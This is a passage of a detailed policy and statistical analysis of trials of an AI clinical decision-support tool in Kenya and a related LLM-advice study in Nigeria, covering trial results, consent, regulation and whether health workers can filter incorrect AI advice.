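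Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and officer, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues express the result as a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

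The effects of a clinical mistake may not show within the trial's two weeks of follow-up. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, where she heard a sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. If she had sent him home, his family might well have said in the trial's follow-up call that his cold was better. One case doesn't show that the tool improves health, but it illustrates a benefit that the main outcome could easily miss.

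The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence of better care, but it is strong evidence only of better notes. The record system let officers copy the model's suggestions into the notes, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading the model's writing.

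The findings on prescribing are less encouraging. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics when the officer had the tool and 79% when the officer did not. The researchers judged the treatment correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. They found no significant differences in malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or diagnoses of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were very small, with only 59 malaria prescriptions in the whole trial, so the trial could have missed real improvements.

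Officers' freedom to ignore the tool may be part of the explanation. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their decision unjustified in 716. In the rollout study, clinicians had resolved more red alerts only after their managers began to coach and rank them. The trial added no such pressure, so officers' participation was more voluntary, but the tool may have been less effective.

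The comparison group also had earlier experience with AI. Penda's clinicians had been able to use some version of AI Consult since February 2024, and several staff told Obong’o and colleagues that they learned from it. Officers who had picked up better habits from the software would keep some of them after losing access, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

The panel considered 42 of the 1,000 red alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Across the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. A separate safety board looked at the data after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping the trial. The rollout study's hidden alerts show why such safeguards matter. But the abstract's statement that AI assistance "was safe" goes too far. Hospital stays and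 deaths were so rare that the confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with a near doubling of the odds. Agweyu and colleagues say later in the article that finding no difference does not prove that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

The model cost about US$0.04 per patient, excluding the record system, training and technical support. Spending on antibiotics was US$0.15 lower per patient with the tool, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs. The researchers had not planned this spending comparison in advance. The tool did not noticeably slow officers down this time, as the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

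### Why the adjusted ratio favours the tool

More of the tool's patients had a treatment failure, and the unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the tool. The adjusted result favors the tool, most likely because the two groups' patients came from different clinics.

The researchers drew lots to decide which officers got the tool, and this did not balance the number of patients in the two groups at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics because patients there are sicker or poorer, the group with a larger share of its patients from those clinics will look worse for reasons unrelated to the software.

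| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 16 failures in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears to do harm when the clinics' figures are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by, in effect, comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining those comparisons. The trial's model also allowed for differences between officers, so that one very busy officer with unusually many failures could not dominate the result.

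The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use, particularly as the researchers' general approach was to adjust every analysis in this way. It is still fragile. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this may overstate how far the clinics agreed, because the model pulls each clinic's result towards the average for all of them. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That describes the adjusted ratio fairly, but listeners probably wouldn't realise that the group with the tool had eight more failures.

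### What written consent would cost in a bigger trial

Before the trial, Agweyu and colleagues calculated that they needed 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The rate in the comparison group was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed, although they later wrote that failures were rarer than expected. The trial's weakness was that it could reliably detect only a halving of failures, which was a lot to expect from software that gives advice. Even so, the trial arguably meets Emanuel and colleagues' requirement of scientific validity, because its results showed that a very large benefit was unlikely, which nobody knew beforehand.

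Detecting a smaller benefit would take far more people. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The original trial enrolled 9,691 people in 86 days, or about 113 a day, and screened 1.8 people for each one enrolled. At those rates, enrolling 139,000 in the same clinics would mean screening about 250,000 people over 3.4 years. By then, the results would apply to an obsolete model. Agweyu and colleagues already describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer versions are likely to perform better.

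Lighter consent would be much faster. The rollout study, which relied on the general form, gathered 39,849 usable visits in 79 days, or about 500 a day. At that pace, 139,000 visits would take nine months. Skipping the consent conversation would also let researchers include emergencies, which the trial left out even though the quality of advice matters most in them. The trial also makes the case for minimal risk stronger than it was before the rollout, because reviewers checked 1,000 red alerts and linked no serious harm to the tool.

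Yet consent accounts for only part of the difference in speed. The trial's staff also phoned every patient at least twice, and they lost touch with only 90 of 9,702. In the rollout study, fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. People are presumably more likely to answer a call if they have agreed to it and know what it is for. A trial that skipped the consent conversation might save months but never learn what happened to most of its patients.

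The conversations themselves would be affordable for a large funder. If each took ten minutes, asking enough people to enrol 139,000 would take roughly 26,000 hours, or 13 years for one full-time research assistant. The cost would be high for a clinic chain but small compared with the US$40 million that an investigator interviewed by Youssef and colleagues said a randomised trial is assumed to cost. The investigator called that assumption unethical, because poorer countries need good evidence at a price they can afford.

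NPR says 139,000 patients would be needed because treatment failures are rare, but the trial report gives its similar estimate, more than 100,000, for hospital stays and deaths, which are much rarer. By a standard calculation, confirming a 23% reduction in treatment failures would take about 39,000 patients, if each officer again sees about 90 of them.

That condition about officers matters more than consent. Some officers are more careful than others, so patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and each additional one adds less information. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, equal to 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike their results are. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. If the same 103 officers saw all 139,000 patients, each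 would see about 1,350 and the design effect would rise to 8.6. The trial would then provide about as much information as 16,000 independent patients.

A better trial would therefore recruit more officers instead of running for years at Penda. It would need about 430 officers, a little over four times as many as before, to reach the 39,000 patients. If the additional clinics enrolled patients at the same rate, the trial would finish in about three months, with written consent from everyone. So the case for a waiver is weaker than it seems from the 3.4-year figure, at least when treatment failure is the outcome.

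A trial that measures hospital stays and deaths may need enough patients to justify a lighter form of consent. Clinics could put up notices and let patients opt out, while research assistants seek written consent from a smaller group and follow them closely by phone. Researchers would still have no reason to skip properly asking the officers for consent, since even a very large trial would involve far fewer officers than patients, and the trial measures the officers' work.

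### Who paid, and where the results apply

The Gates Foundation funded the trial and, according to the report, had no role in its design, analysis or publication. OpenAI had no such role either, a clear improvement on the rollout study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, though Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before the offer. Two authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda, so they could profit if the tool makes the company more valuable.

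The researchers took steps to limit the influence of these interests on the results. The assistants who followed up patients worked independently of Penda, the physicians who judged the outcomes did not know which group each patient was in, and statisticians from outside the company planned the analysis. The team also published a main result that fell short of its sponsor's hopes. When PATH (2025) announced the trial, it had spoken of sparing patients unnecessary repeat visits. The interests are more visible in the publicity for the findings. The University of Birmingham put improved clinician decisions in its headline and patients' outcomes in the line below. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

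Other clinics could not simply adopt the tool. The instructions given to the model are public, but the record system around them is proprietary. A demonstration copy costs US$700 to set up and up to US$500 a month to host. Full commercial use requires a separate negotiation with Penda and its software supplier.

The trial also doesn't show how the tool would perform in rural public clinics. Penda is a private company with clinics in and around Nairobi. Many of its patients come from informal settlements, but its clinics have electronic records, a laboratory and a pharmacy. It also audits its clinicians regularly and gives them feedback. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a weaker clinic might benefit more because it has more errors to correct. That is plausible where errors come from gaps in knowledge, but not where a rural public clinic lacks the drug or the test.

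## Who approved the Kenyan studies, and what the device regulator left out

Several Kenyan bodies approved the two Nairobi studies of AI Consult, but none of them was responsible for testing the software itself. That would normally fall to a medical device regulator, which in Kenya is the Pharmacy and Poisons Board. Agweyu and colleagues report that the Board found the product outside its scope, so they did not apply for a Kenyan equivalent of the US investigational device exemption, which allows an unapproved device to be tested on patients. They do not give the Board's reasons.

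### The approval chain

| Body | What it mainly checks | Rollout study | Trial with written consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amref ethics committee | Risks, design and consent | Approved | Approved |
| National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation (NACOSTI) | Who may do research in Kenya | Licensed | Licensed |
| Nairobi County | Research within the county | Approved | Approved |
| Kiambu County | Research within the county | Not asked | Approved |
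| Ministry of Health | Fit with national policy | Approved | No approval reported |
| Digital Health Agency | Digital systems and health data | Approved | No approval reported |
| Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Safety and performance of medical devices | Not mentioned | Found the tool outside its scope |

The ethics committee did most of the substantive review, and its work on the trial continued after approval. Investigators had to tell the committee about every death or hospital stay within 48 hours of learning of it. Until the trial's data become public, the committee also reviews outside researchers' requests to see individual records.

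NACOSTI accredits Kenya's ethics committees and licenses research projects. It expects foreign researchers to have a Kenyan partner and studies of people to have ethics approval, so its licence mostly confirms that others have done their checks.

Counties have run most public health services since the 2010 constitution, and the research could take place only in counties that permitted it. Korom and colleagues left out Penda's Githurai 45 clinic, which is in Kiambu County, because they had sought approval only in Nairobi. The later trial had Kiambu's permission and included the clinic. One of Korom's co-authors works for Nairobi County, which approved the study. That co-author may have had no part in the approval, but the article doesn't explain how the county kept the two roles separate.

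The project described as quality improvement lists more government approvals than the one described as a trial. Kenya's health minister welcomed the trial in PATH's launch announcement, but that is not the same as reviewing it.

Neither article names an ethics committee in the United States or Britain. An American company paid for the first study, and an American organisation sponsored the second with a British university as partner, so under the CIOMS guidelines and the Declaration of Helsinki both needed review abroad as well as in Kenya. Such reviews may have taken place but gone unreported. Review in both countries is feasible, since the AEA RCT Registry entry for *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a study in Nigeria, lists approvals from Yale University and the Kano State health ministry.

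### Why the Board may have declined

AI Consult appears to meet the legal definition of a medical device. The *Pharmacy and Poisons Act* (1956), as amended, includes software that its maker intends for the diagnosis, monitoring or treatment of disease. The tool comments on a particular patient's diagnosis and suggests what to do about it. Penda could argue that it checks clinicians' decisions and does not itself diagnose anyone, but that distinction seems weak.

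The Board may instead have relied on the Act's definition of a clinical trial, which covers only studies of pharmaceutical products. *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Conduct of Clinical Trials) Rules* (2022) are broader, requiring the Board's written authorisation for a trial of any health product and counting medical devices and health technologies among the products under test. The same rules exempt randomised trials "relating to behavioural intervention", and a trial of software meant to change how clinicians prescribe could arguably qualify. Agweyu and colleagues write that the *product* was out of scope, which suggests that the Board did not consider AI Consult a device.

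Authorisation would have added some protections. The clinical trial rules require participant insurance from a Kenyan insurer, declarations of conflicts of interest, a plan for access after the trial, and site inspections. The Board must also publish which applications it approves and rejects. A sponsor must have completed a trial in adults before applying to include children. In this trial, children joined at the same time as adults and made up 38% of the patients in the main result.

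Much of the rest of the rules would have made little sense for software. An applicant must supply a certificate of analysis and a picture of the product, the site must have a designated pharmacy, and the safety board must include a toxicologist. The rules don't cover what happens when a supplier changes its model or a clinic rewrites the instructions that determine which alerts are red.

The more important loss was an independent check on the software's engineering. When Penda introduced AI Consult, replies slowed dramatically when many clinicians used it at once, which testing before the launch had missed. Penda found the cause by watching clinicians at work and then rebuilt part of the code. In the later trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits. Both teams fixed their problems, and neither article links them to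 an injury. But a device regulator should ask how an alert system performs with a hundred users, which an ethics committee has little reason to do.

Other Kenyan rules did not fill the gap. *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Registration of Health Products and Technologies) Rules* (2022) prohibit anyone from importing, manufacturing or selling an unregistered health technology, but they apply only to products the Board considers within its remit. *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* (2022) cover technologies used in health care and name software as a device. Yet they define an adverse event as something that happens during treatment with a pharmaceutical product, and the national monitoring centre collects reports on products the Board has authorised. A clinician would have had no obvious place to report a dangerous AI alert outside Penda and the study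 team.

### What data and digital health law add

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health data as sensitive. Organisations that handle it need a legal basis, must register with the Data Protection Commissioner, and must assess high-risk uses in advance. According to Clyde & Co's *Compliance update for healthcare providers* (2025), Kenya's medical council gave existing health facilities until 31 March 2025 to obtain a certificate from the Commissioner. That deadline fell midway through the rollout study. The certificate concerns how a clinic handles data and does not show that its software gives good advice.

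The Act also requires the person's consent and confirmed safeguards before sensitive data is processed outside Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues report that they complied with the Act and removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processed any notes. It is less clear whether this takes the notes outside the Act, because Penda's system has to attach each reply to the right patient's record, so Penda, at least, can still trace the note to a person. If the notes are still personal data, and if OpenAI processed them abroad, as seems likely, patients' consent was a legal question as well as an ethical one. This matters most for the 11,664 eligible visits in the rollout study in which the patient had not agreed even to Penda's general form.

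The *Digital Health Act* (2023) created the Digital Health Agency and could eventually provide some of the missing technical review. Draft regulations from 2024 would have required the Agency to certify any digital tool used in care, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Kenya's Ministry of Health reported in *Kenya Takes Major Step Towards Digital Health Transformation with New Regulations* (2025) that ministers were still discussing the regulations with members of parliament in April 2025, as the rollout study ended and the trial began. The Agency therefore approved the first study before it had these certification powers. The later version, *The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025*, provides for testing, audits and the withdrawal of certificates.

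Kenya also launched a national AI strategy on 27 March 2025. It lists steps towards regulating AI (EY, 2025), but it imposed no requirements on either study.

### The Board's new software guideline

About a year after the trial began, the Board moved to regulate the kind of product it had left out. Reports differ on how far it has got. On 16 April, Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called the new guideline a draft. Six days later, The Star (2026) reported that the Board had published it and now required proof of safety before sale. In May, Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, wrote that the Board was still drafting rules for health AI, with the strictest standards for tools that help diagnose illness or guide treatment.

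AI Consult would probably fall into that category. Its makers would then have to show that the software works as specified and that its output is medically meaningful, keep a record of versions, and report on its performance every year. These duties address the problems at Penda much better than the drug rules do.

Other parts of the guideline could keep such tools out altogether. The Board wants developers to train AI on Kenyan data, but Penda did not train GPT-4o and cannot show what went into it. The Board could get most of the benefit of local training data by requiring tests on Kenyan cases, whatever the model was trained on. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the Board's work on devices, told The Star that developers must also show that data will stay in Kenya and not reach third parties. Read literally, that would rule out sending notes to almost any foreign company's model. A clinic could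 instead run an open-weight model on its own computers if it had the equipment and the staff to maintain it.

Wairimu also told The Star that the Board has the capacity to check such software, has hired experts and is adding more. Ireri and Omondi (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*, describe a nine-member outside committee that assesses technical files, reviews guidelines and evaluates trials for all medical devices. To save work, the Board can rely on decisions by foreign regulators. Muchangi (2025) reported that, under a health agreement with the United States, Kenya is to accept authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for some medical products by December 2026. This makes sense for a vaccine that the FDA has studied for months, but it doesn't help the Board assess software that the FDA does not regulate.

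### How richer countries would classify the tool

The FDA may well not regulate AI Consult. In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must not analyse images or signals, must work from medical information, and must advise a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

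AI Consult reads notes and advises clinicians, so an exemption would depend mainly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The tool gives a rationale with each alert, which supports an exemption. But a language model's stated rationale may not be what produced its answer, and a clinician with patients waiting has little time to check. The FDA has also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, and some red alerts concern emergencies. The agency's January 2026 guidance relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, which makes an exemption somewhat more likely.

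Even if the FDA classified the tool as a device, a trial might not need the agency's permission. American researchers apply to the FDA only when a device study poses a significant risk. For other device studies, an ethics committee's approval is enough, although rules on consent and monitoring still apply.

The European Union is stricter. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Hospitals may make devices for their own use without that assessment if they meet certain conditions, including not passing the device to another organisation. Penda built AI Consult with an outside supplier and is willing to negotiate commercial licences, so it would probably not qualify for this exemption for long.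 In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the classification rules for software, and the EU's separate AI Act does not yet apply its high-risk duties to medical devices.

Britain falls between the two. It would probably treat AI Consult as a device, but its rules come from older European law that puts much decision-support software in the lowest class, class I. The maker of a class I device declares its own product compliant and registers it with the regulator. The government has said it wants to move more software into higher classes.

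The Kenyan Board's decision therefore resembles one an American developer might legally obtain at home. But a large American hospital often has its own software engineers and lawyers, as well as malpractice insurers who will ask questions, and a clinic chain in Nairobi has fewer of these.

### Ethics dumping and the TRUST Code

Critics sometimes describe foreign-funded health research as ethics dumping, and they often cite the drug company Pfizer's 1996 trial in Nigeria. The term covers sponsors who deliberately go abroad to escape rules, as well as researchers who carelessly fail to notice that safeguards they take for granted at home are missing.

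The best-known response is the TRUST Code, published in 2018 as the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*. It came out of an EU-funded project whose advisers included sex workers in Nairobi, many of whom had taken part in HIV research, and San communities in South Africa. Its 23 articles are based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, local people should help decide what researchers study, and an ethics committee in the host country should approve the work even if one abroad already has. Researchers should not move a study to a poorer country if a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict it, with narrow exceptions for reasons such as a disease that occurs only in the poorer country.

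The European Commission applies the code to research it funds. It funded neither Nairobi study, so the code did not bind them, but it is still a useful test.

The facts of the Kenyan studies do not support a charge of deliberate dumping. Penda had worked on decision support for years before OpenAI paid for a study, and the study addressed a question about Penda's own patients. The trial's researchers asked the device regulator for a decision and published the answer, which people trying to avoid a regulator rarely do. A Kenyan researcher led the trial, and Kenyan physicians judged its outcomes. An American clinic chain could probably have run a similar study with only an ethics committee's approval.

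Carelessness is a more plausible charge, at least against the rollout study. Korom and colleagues do not mention the device regulator. In the EU, the same software would probably have needed an outside assessment before clinicians used it in tens of thousands of visits. The lack of any reported review in the sponsors' own countries also matters, because a committee there could have asked OpenAI whether it would accept the same arrangements at home.

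The TRUST Code also has a weakness in such cases because it relies heavily on approval by a local committee, which both studies had. If the committee lacks the expertise to examine the software, researchers can follow this part of the code without anyone checking the tool on patients' behalf.

### Can ethics committees review AI?

Evidence on African committees' ability to review AI is mostly indirect. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people who develop or study health AI in 13 countries, including two people in Kenya. It concludes that many developers, regulators and researchers lack formal training in AI ethics, and that this leads to dependence on foreign experts, weak oversight and inconsistent ethical assessments.

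Those interviews support only a modest conclusion, because the interviewees build or study AI and do not speak for ethics committees. With one to three people per country, the results also cannot describe Kenya in particular. The team recruited the interviewees from among the grantees of a Canadian funder. It reports consulting only a Swiss ethics committee, which found that the interviews needed no approval, so the study, which is about weak local oversight, apparently had no local review.

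The Amref committee's reported reasons for not requiring further consent in the rollout study concerned routine care and anonymous data. They did not cover how often the model was wrong or how the software performed under heavy use. The committee may have discussed both, since an article summarises a decision in a sentence or two. Still, these are the reasons one would expect from a committee that knows research ethics well but has no software specialist to consult.

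Training every ethics committee in machine learning would be slow and probably unnecessary. When a study tests a new drug, the committee relies on a drug regulator to check the chemistry and concentrates on whether the study treats people properly. The Board's decision left the Amref committee without comparable help from a regulator.

### The cost of delay

Every additional approval takes time, and patients may suffer in the meantime. Vota (2025) makes this argument in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* He cites an estimated global shortage of 2.8 million physicians and argues that poorer countries will never train enough by the usual route. For many patients, in his view, the choice is between AI-assisted care and no care. If AI diagnoses better than the available alternative, he considers withholding it as hard to defend as withholding any other life-saving treatment.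 He wants regulators to fast-track tools that have worked in similar places, with a check that they suit local conditions.

This deserves to be taken seriously because regulators tend to be more cautious than patients' interests require. If an approved tool kills someone, the victim can be named and the death may lead to an inquiry, whereas nobody can identify the people a delayed tool would have saved. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and the benefit lost to each month of delay may be growing.

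However, the argument fits Penda poorly because its patients would have seen a licensed clinician, in a clinic with a laboratory and a pharmacy, with or without the software. Chris Zielinski, a reader of Vota's article, questioned how much staff time AI saves if a trained person must supervise it. AI Consult was not designed to save staff time. It may improve consultations, but only for people who already have access to a clinic.

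The clinical trial rules give the Board 30 working days to decide, which could delay the tool at Penda by about six weeks. Penda sees more than 42,000 patients in that time. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so if every visit benefited equally, which is a generous assumption, the delay would mean roughly 210 additional failures. The trial's uncertainty range extends from about 550 additional failures to 40 fewer. More than four in five failures in the trial involved neither a hospital stay nor a death. The harm to patients from a delay is real, but it is not obviously larger than the risk of running an alert system that nobody outside the company has tested.

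The existing approvals were not particularly slow either. The trial's ethics file dates from 2025 and enrolment began on 22 April, so the ethics review and the permissions that followed apparently took less than four months. PATH announced the trial six weeks before the first patient joined, and the Board could perhaps have done its review in that time. Publication took far longer. The last patients finished their two weeks of follow-up at the end of July 2025, and the article appeared in June 2026. Anyone worried about lives lost to delay should worry about those ten months at least as much as about the approvals, because other clinics had to decide about similar tools without the full results.

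Vota's argument is stronger for places with no clinician, where a regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty. But those places also have nobody to catch the software's mistakes, which makes testing it beforehand more valuable.

A second objection is that when foreign ethicists treat the approval of Kenyan institutions as insufficient, they can imply that Kenyans are unable to judge risks to Kenyans, an attitude with a long colonial history. Kenya has its own laws, ethics committees and elected governments, and its institutions approved these studies. It may also sensibly choose a different balance of risk and benefit from Europe's, because its patients have more to gain from better primary care.

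This is a good reason not to give foreign committees the final decision, but a weaker reason for sponsors to skip review at home. That review exists to restrain the sponsor, and the Kenyan committee can still refuse the study. One can also respect Kenyan institutions without thinking the Board's decision was wise. The Board itself has since proposed to regulate software that guides diagnosis and treatment. It could do so without adding much delay if its device specialists reviewed the software while the ethics committee reviewed the study, but the current rules make applicants wait for the committee's recommendation first.

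## Nigeria: testing AI advice without letting it reach the patient

In early 2025, patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, took part in a test of AI advice that did not affect their treatment. A community health extension worker wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading an LLM's comments. A physician who had seen neither version then examined and treated the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared both plans with the physician's findings. This design protected patients better than either Kenyan study of AI Consult did. The results also cast doubt on clinicians' ability to reject bad advice, a safeguard that both Kenyan studies relied on.

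### One patient, two consultations

EHA Clinics, a Nigerian company, runs both sites. Patients normally see an extension worker at its community clinic and a physician at its full-service clinic. For the study, every patient at either site saw an extension worker and then a physician. Twenty-one extension workers and eight physicians handled 660 visits between 30 January and 26 May.

Research staff obtained consent from each patient at the start, or from a parent or guardian if the patient was under 18, and accompanied the patient through the visit. The extension worker took a history, examined the patient and typed up a diagnosis and plan, but could not order tests or tell patients anything about their health. In one example from Abaluck and colleagues, a woman had a painful leg joint and a high blood pressure of 163/107, and the worker's plan included the painkiller naproxen.

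The clinic's software sent the note to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, with instructions describing the clinic's tests, its treatment rules and the limits of an extension worker's training. The model's advice in this case was to measure the blood pressure again, check the joint for swelling, and be careful with naproxen, which can raise blood pressure. The worker could then revise the plan or keep it.

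Next, patients repeated their story to the physician, who made a diagnosis, ordered any tests, prescribed treatment and sent them home. That evening or the next day, the physician read the worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which the worker had written with AI advice, and rated the harm each would have done.

Before patients left, research staff approached them again and offered up to three more tests. Anyone with a fever in the past day could take a malaria test. Adults with symptoms such as lasting tiredness could have blood taken to check for anaemia, and women and girls aged seven or over could give a urine sample if they had signs of a urinary infection. Patients had to consent to these tests separately. Abaluck and colleagues had not told patients about them earlier so that the offer would not influence which tests the physician ordered.

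Patients seem to have had a real choice. Among those who qualified for a test or whose physician ordered one, results are missing for 18% of malaria tests, 20% of urine tests and 12% of anaemia tests. Staff failed to carry out some of these tests for reasons other than refusal, so refusal rates were lower than these figures, but they may still have been well above the 3% who declined the Kenyan trial.

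The delay in results is harder to defend. Staff ran the extra tests over the following day or two, and the physician then flagged patients who needed follow-up. The study found 63 abnormal results on tests the physician had not ordered: 45 for anaemia, 12 for urinary infection and six for malaria. Abaluck and colleagues do not report how many of these patients the clinics reached or treated. Without the study nobody would have tested them, so most probably benefited from taking part. But a rapid malaria test takes about 20 minutes, and malaria can become dangerous within a day or two, especially in a small child. Staff could have run that test as soon as the physician had finished the discharge note, though physicians might then have started leaving malaria testing to the researchers.

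### What the physicians found

After reading the tool's comments, the extension workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the tool had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but 10 of 18 workers said in an exit survey that it had made errors. Workers had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which probably discouraged reports.

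The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice lowered that figure by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly a 4-point drop to a 2-point rise). The advice slightly reduced omissions. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

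Physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan, using a scale of reference errors. On this scale, an unnecessary antibiotic takes about five hours of healthy life from a child, and untreated simple malaria takes 11 weeks. The average patient would have lost about six weeks under the original plans, mostly because of a few severe errors. The change with AI advice was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

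Because of a software fault, physicians always read the unassisted plan first until 25 February. They tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, which would have biased the ratings in the AI's favour. Abaluck and colleagues discarded the ratings from those 169 visits, which left 491. The main ratings cover only 450 of these, probably because the survey server was disrupted for a month from 10 April, according to the World Bank's *Replication Package for Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*.

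The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, were no more encouraging. After reading the advice, workers requested 30 fewer malaria tests overall, which was mostly sensible because few patients had malaria in the dry season. They also requested 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, but each set of extra tests found only one more case.

Three academic doctors in Kano reached a more favourable verdict from the written notes. Abaluck and colleagues gave them the records of 59 patients, chosen because the physician had rated the original plan very harmful or the two plans very differently. Two of the three doctors reviewed each patient's records.

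| Plans for the same 59 patients | Academics: original plan | Academics: change with AI | Physicians: original plan | Physicians: change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Could cause short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Raises risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

All three of the academics' changes are statistically significant, and none of the physicians' are. But the two groups' estimates of long-term harm are almost the same, and with only 59 patients, some of the other differences could be due to chance.

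Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, like the woman with the painful joint. The academics gave the AI more credit than the physicians did for advice to treat it. They may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure causes strokes years later. But the physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore leg would take pills for life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, so the academics were giving credit for advice the model was mostly supposed to leave out.

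This matters for the Kenyan studies, whose most favourable findings also came from doctors who read notes. Those doctors could tell whether a plan fit the symptoms in the note, but not whether the clinician had missed a symptom. Missing information was only part of the problem in Kano. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the worker's, the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

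### Can a health worker filter the advice?

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to classify whether following each suggestion would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. It classified 53% as bringing the plan closer, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as having no clear effect. The workers followed about a third of all suggestions. The percentages below, calculated from the study's averages, indicate how well they chose.

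| Subject of the suggestion | Followed when it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care advice | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Overall, workers were barely better than chance at picking out the helpful advice. Many of the helpful suggestions were to ask or check something more, and workers seldom followed those, which lowered the overall result. They showed some judgement about prescriptions and care advice, but still accepted about a third of the unhelpful suggestions about prescriptions.

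Workers could also misapply good advice. In one case the model advised confirming malaria with a test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck.

These figures are limited because the physician's plan is an imperfect standard and GPT-5 may have misjudged some suggestions. The workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they had less reason to think hard. But the researchers had trained them to treat the advice as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with, which is more warning than many health workers would get.

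Consent forms and ethics applications for medical AI often include an assurance that a human makes the final decision. *AI in Service of Community Health* (2026), from Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports community health workers, similarly promises clinical review that catches "what AI gets wrong before it reaches a patient". The value of such a promise depends on who does the reviewing. Developers offer these tools to extension workers because the workers lack a doctor's knowledge, so it is circular to assume that they will recognise the tool's mistakes.

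The study's registration on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, also promised that physicians would make all final treatment decisions. That promise was meaningful in this study because the physician examined the patient without having seen the AI's advice. An ethics committee should therefore ask whether the human will reach an independent judgement or only approve or reject what the software suggests. If workers will only approve or reject suggestions, researchers could give them practice cases with planted errors before the pilot starts and report how many they catch. Patients should also be told that the health worker may follow incorrect advice.

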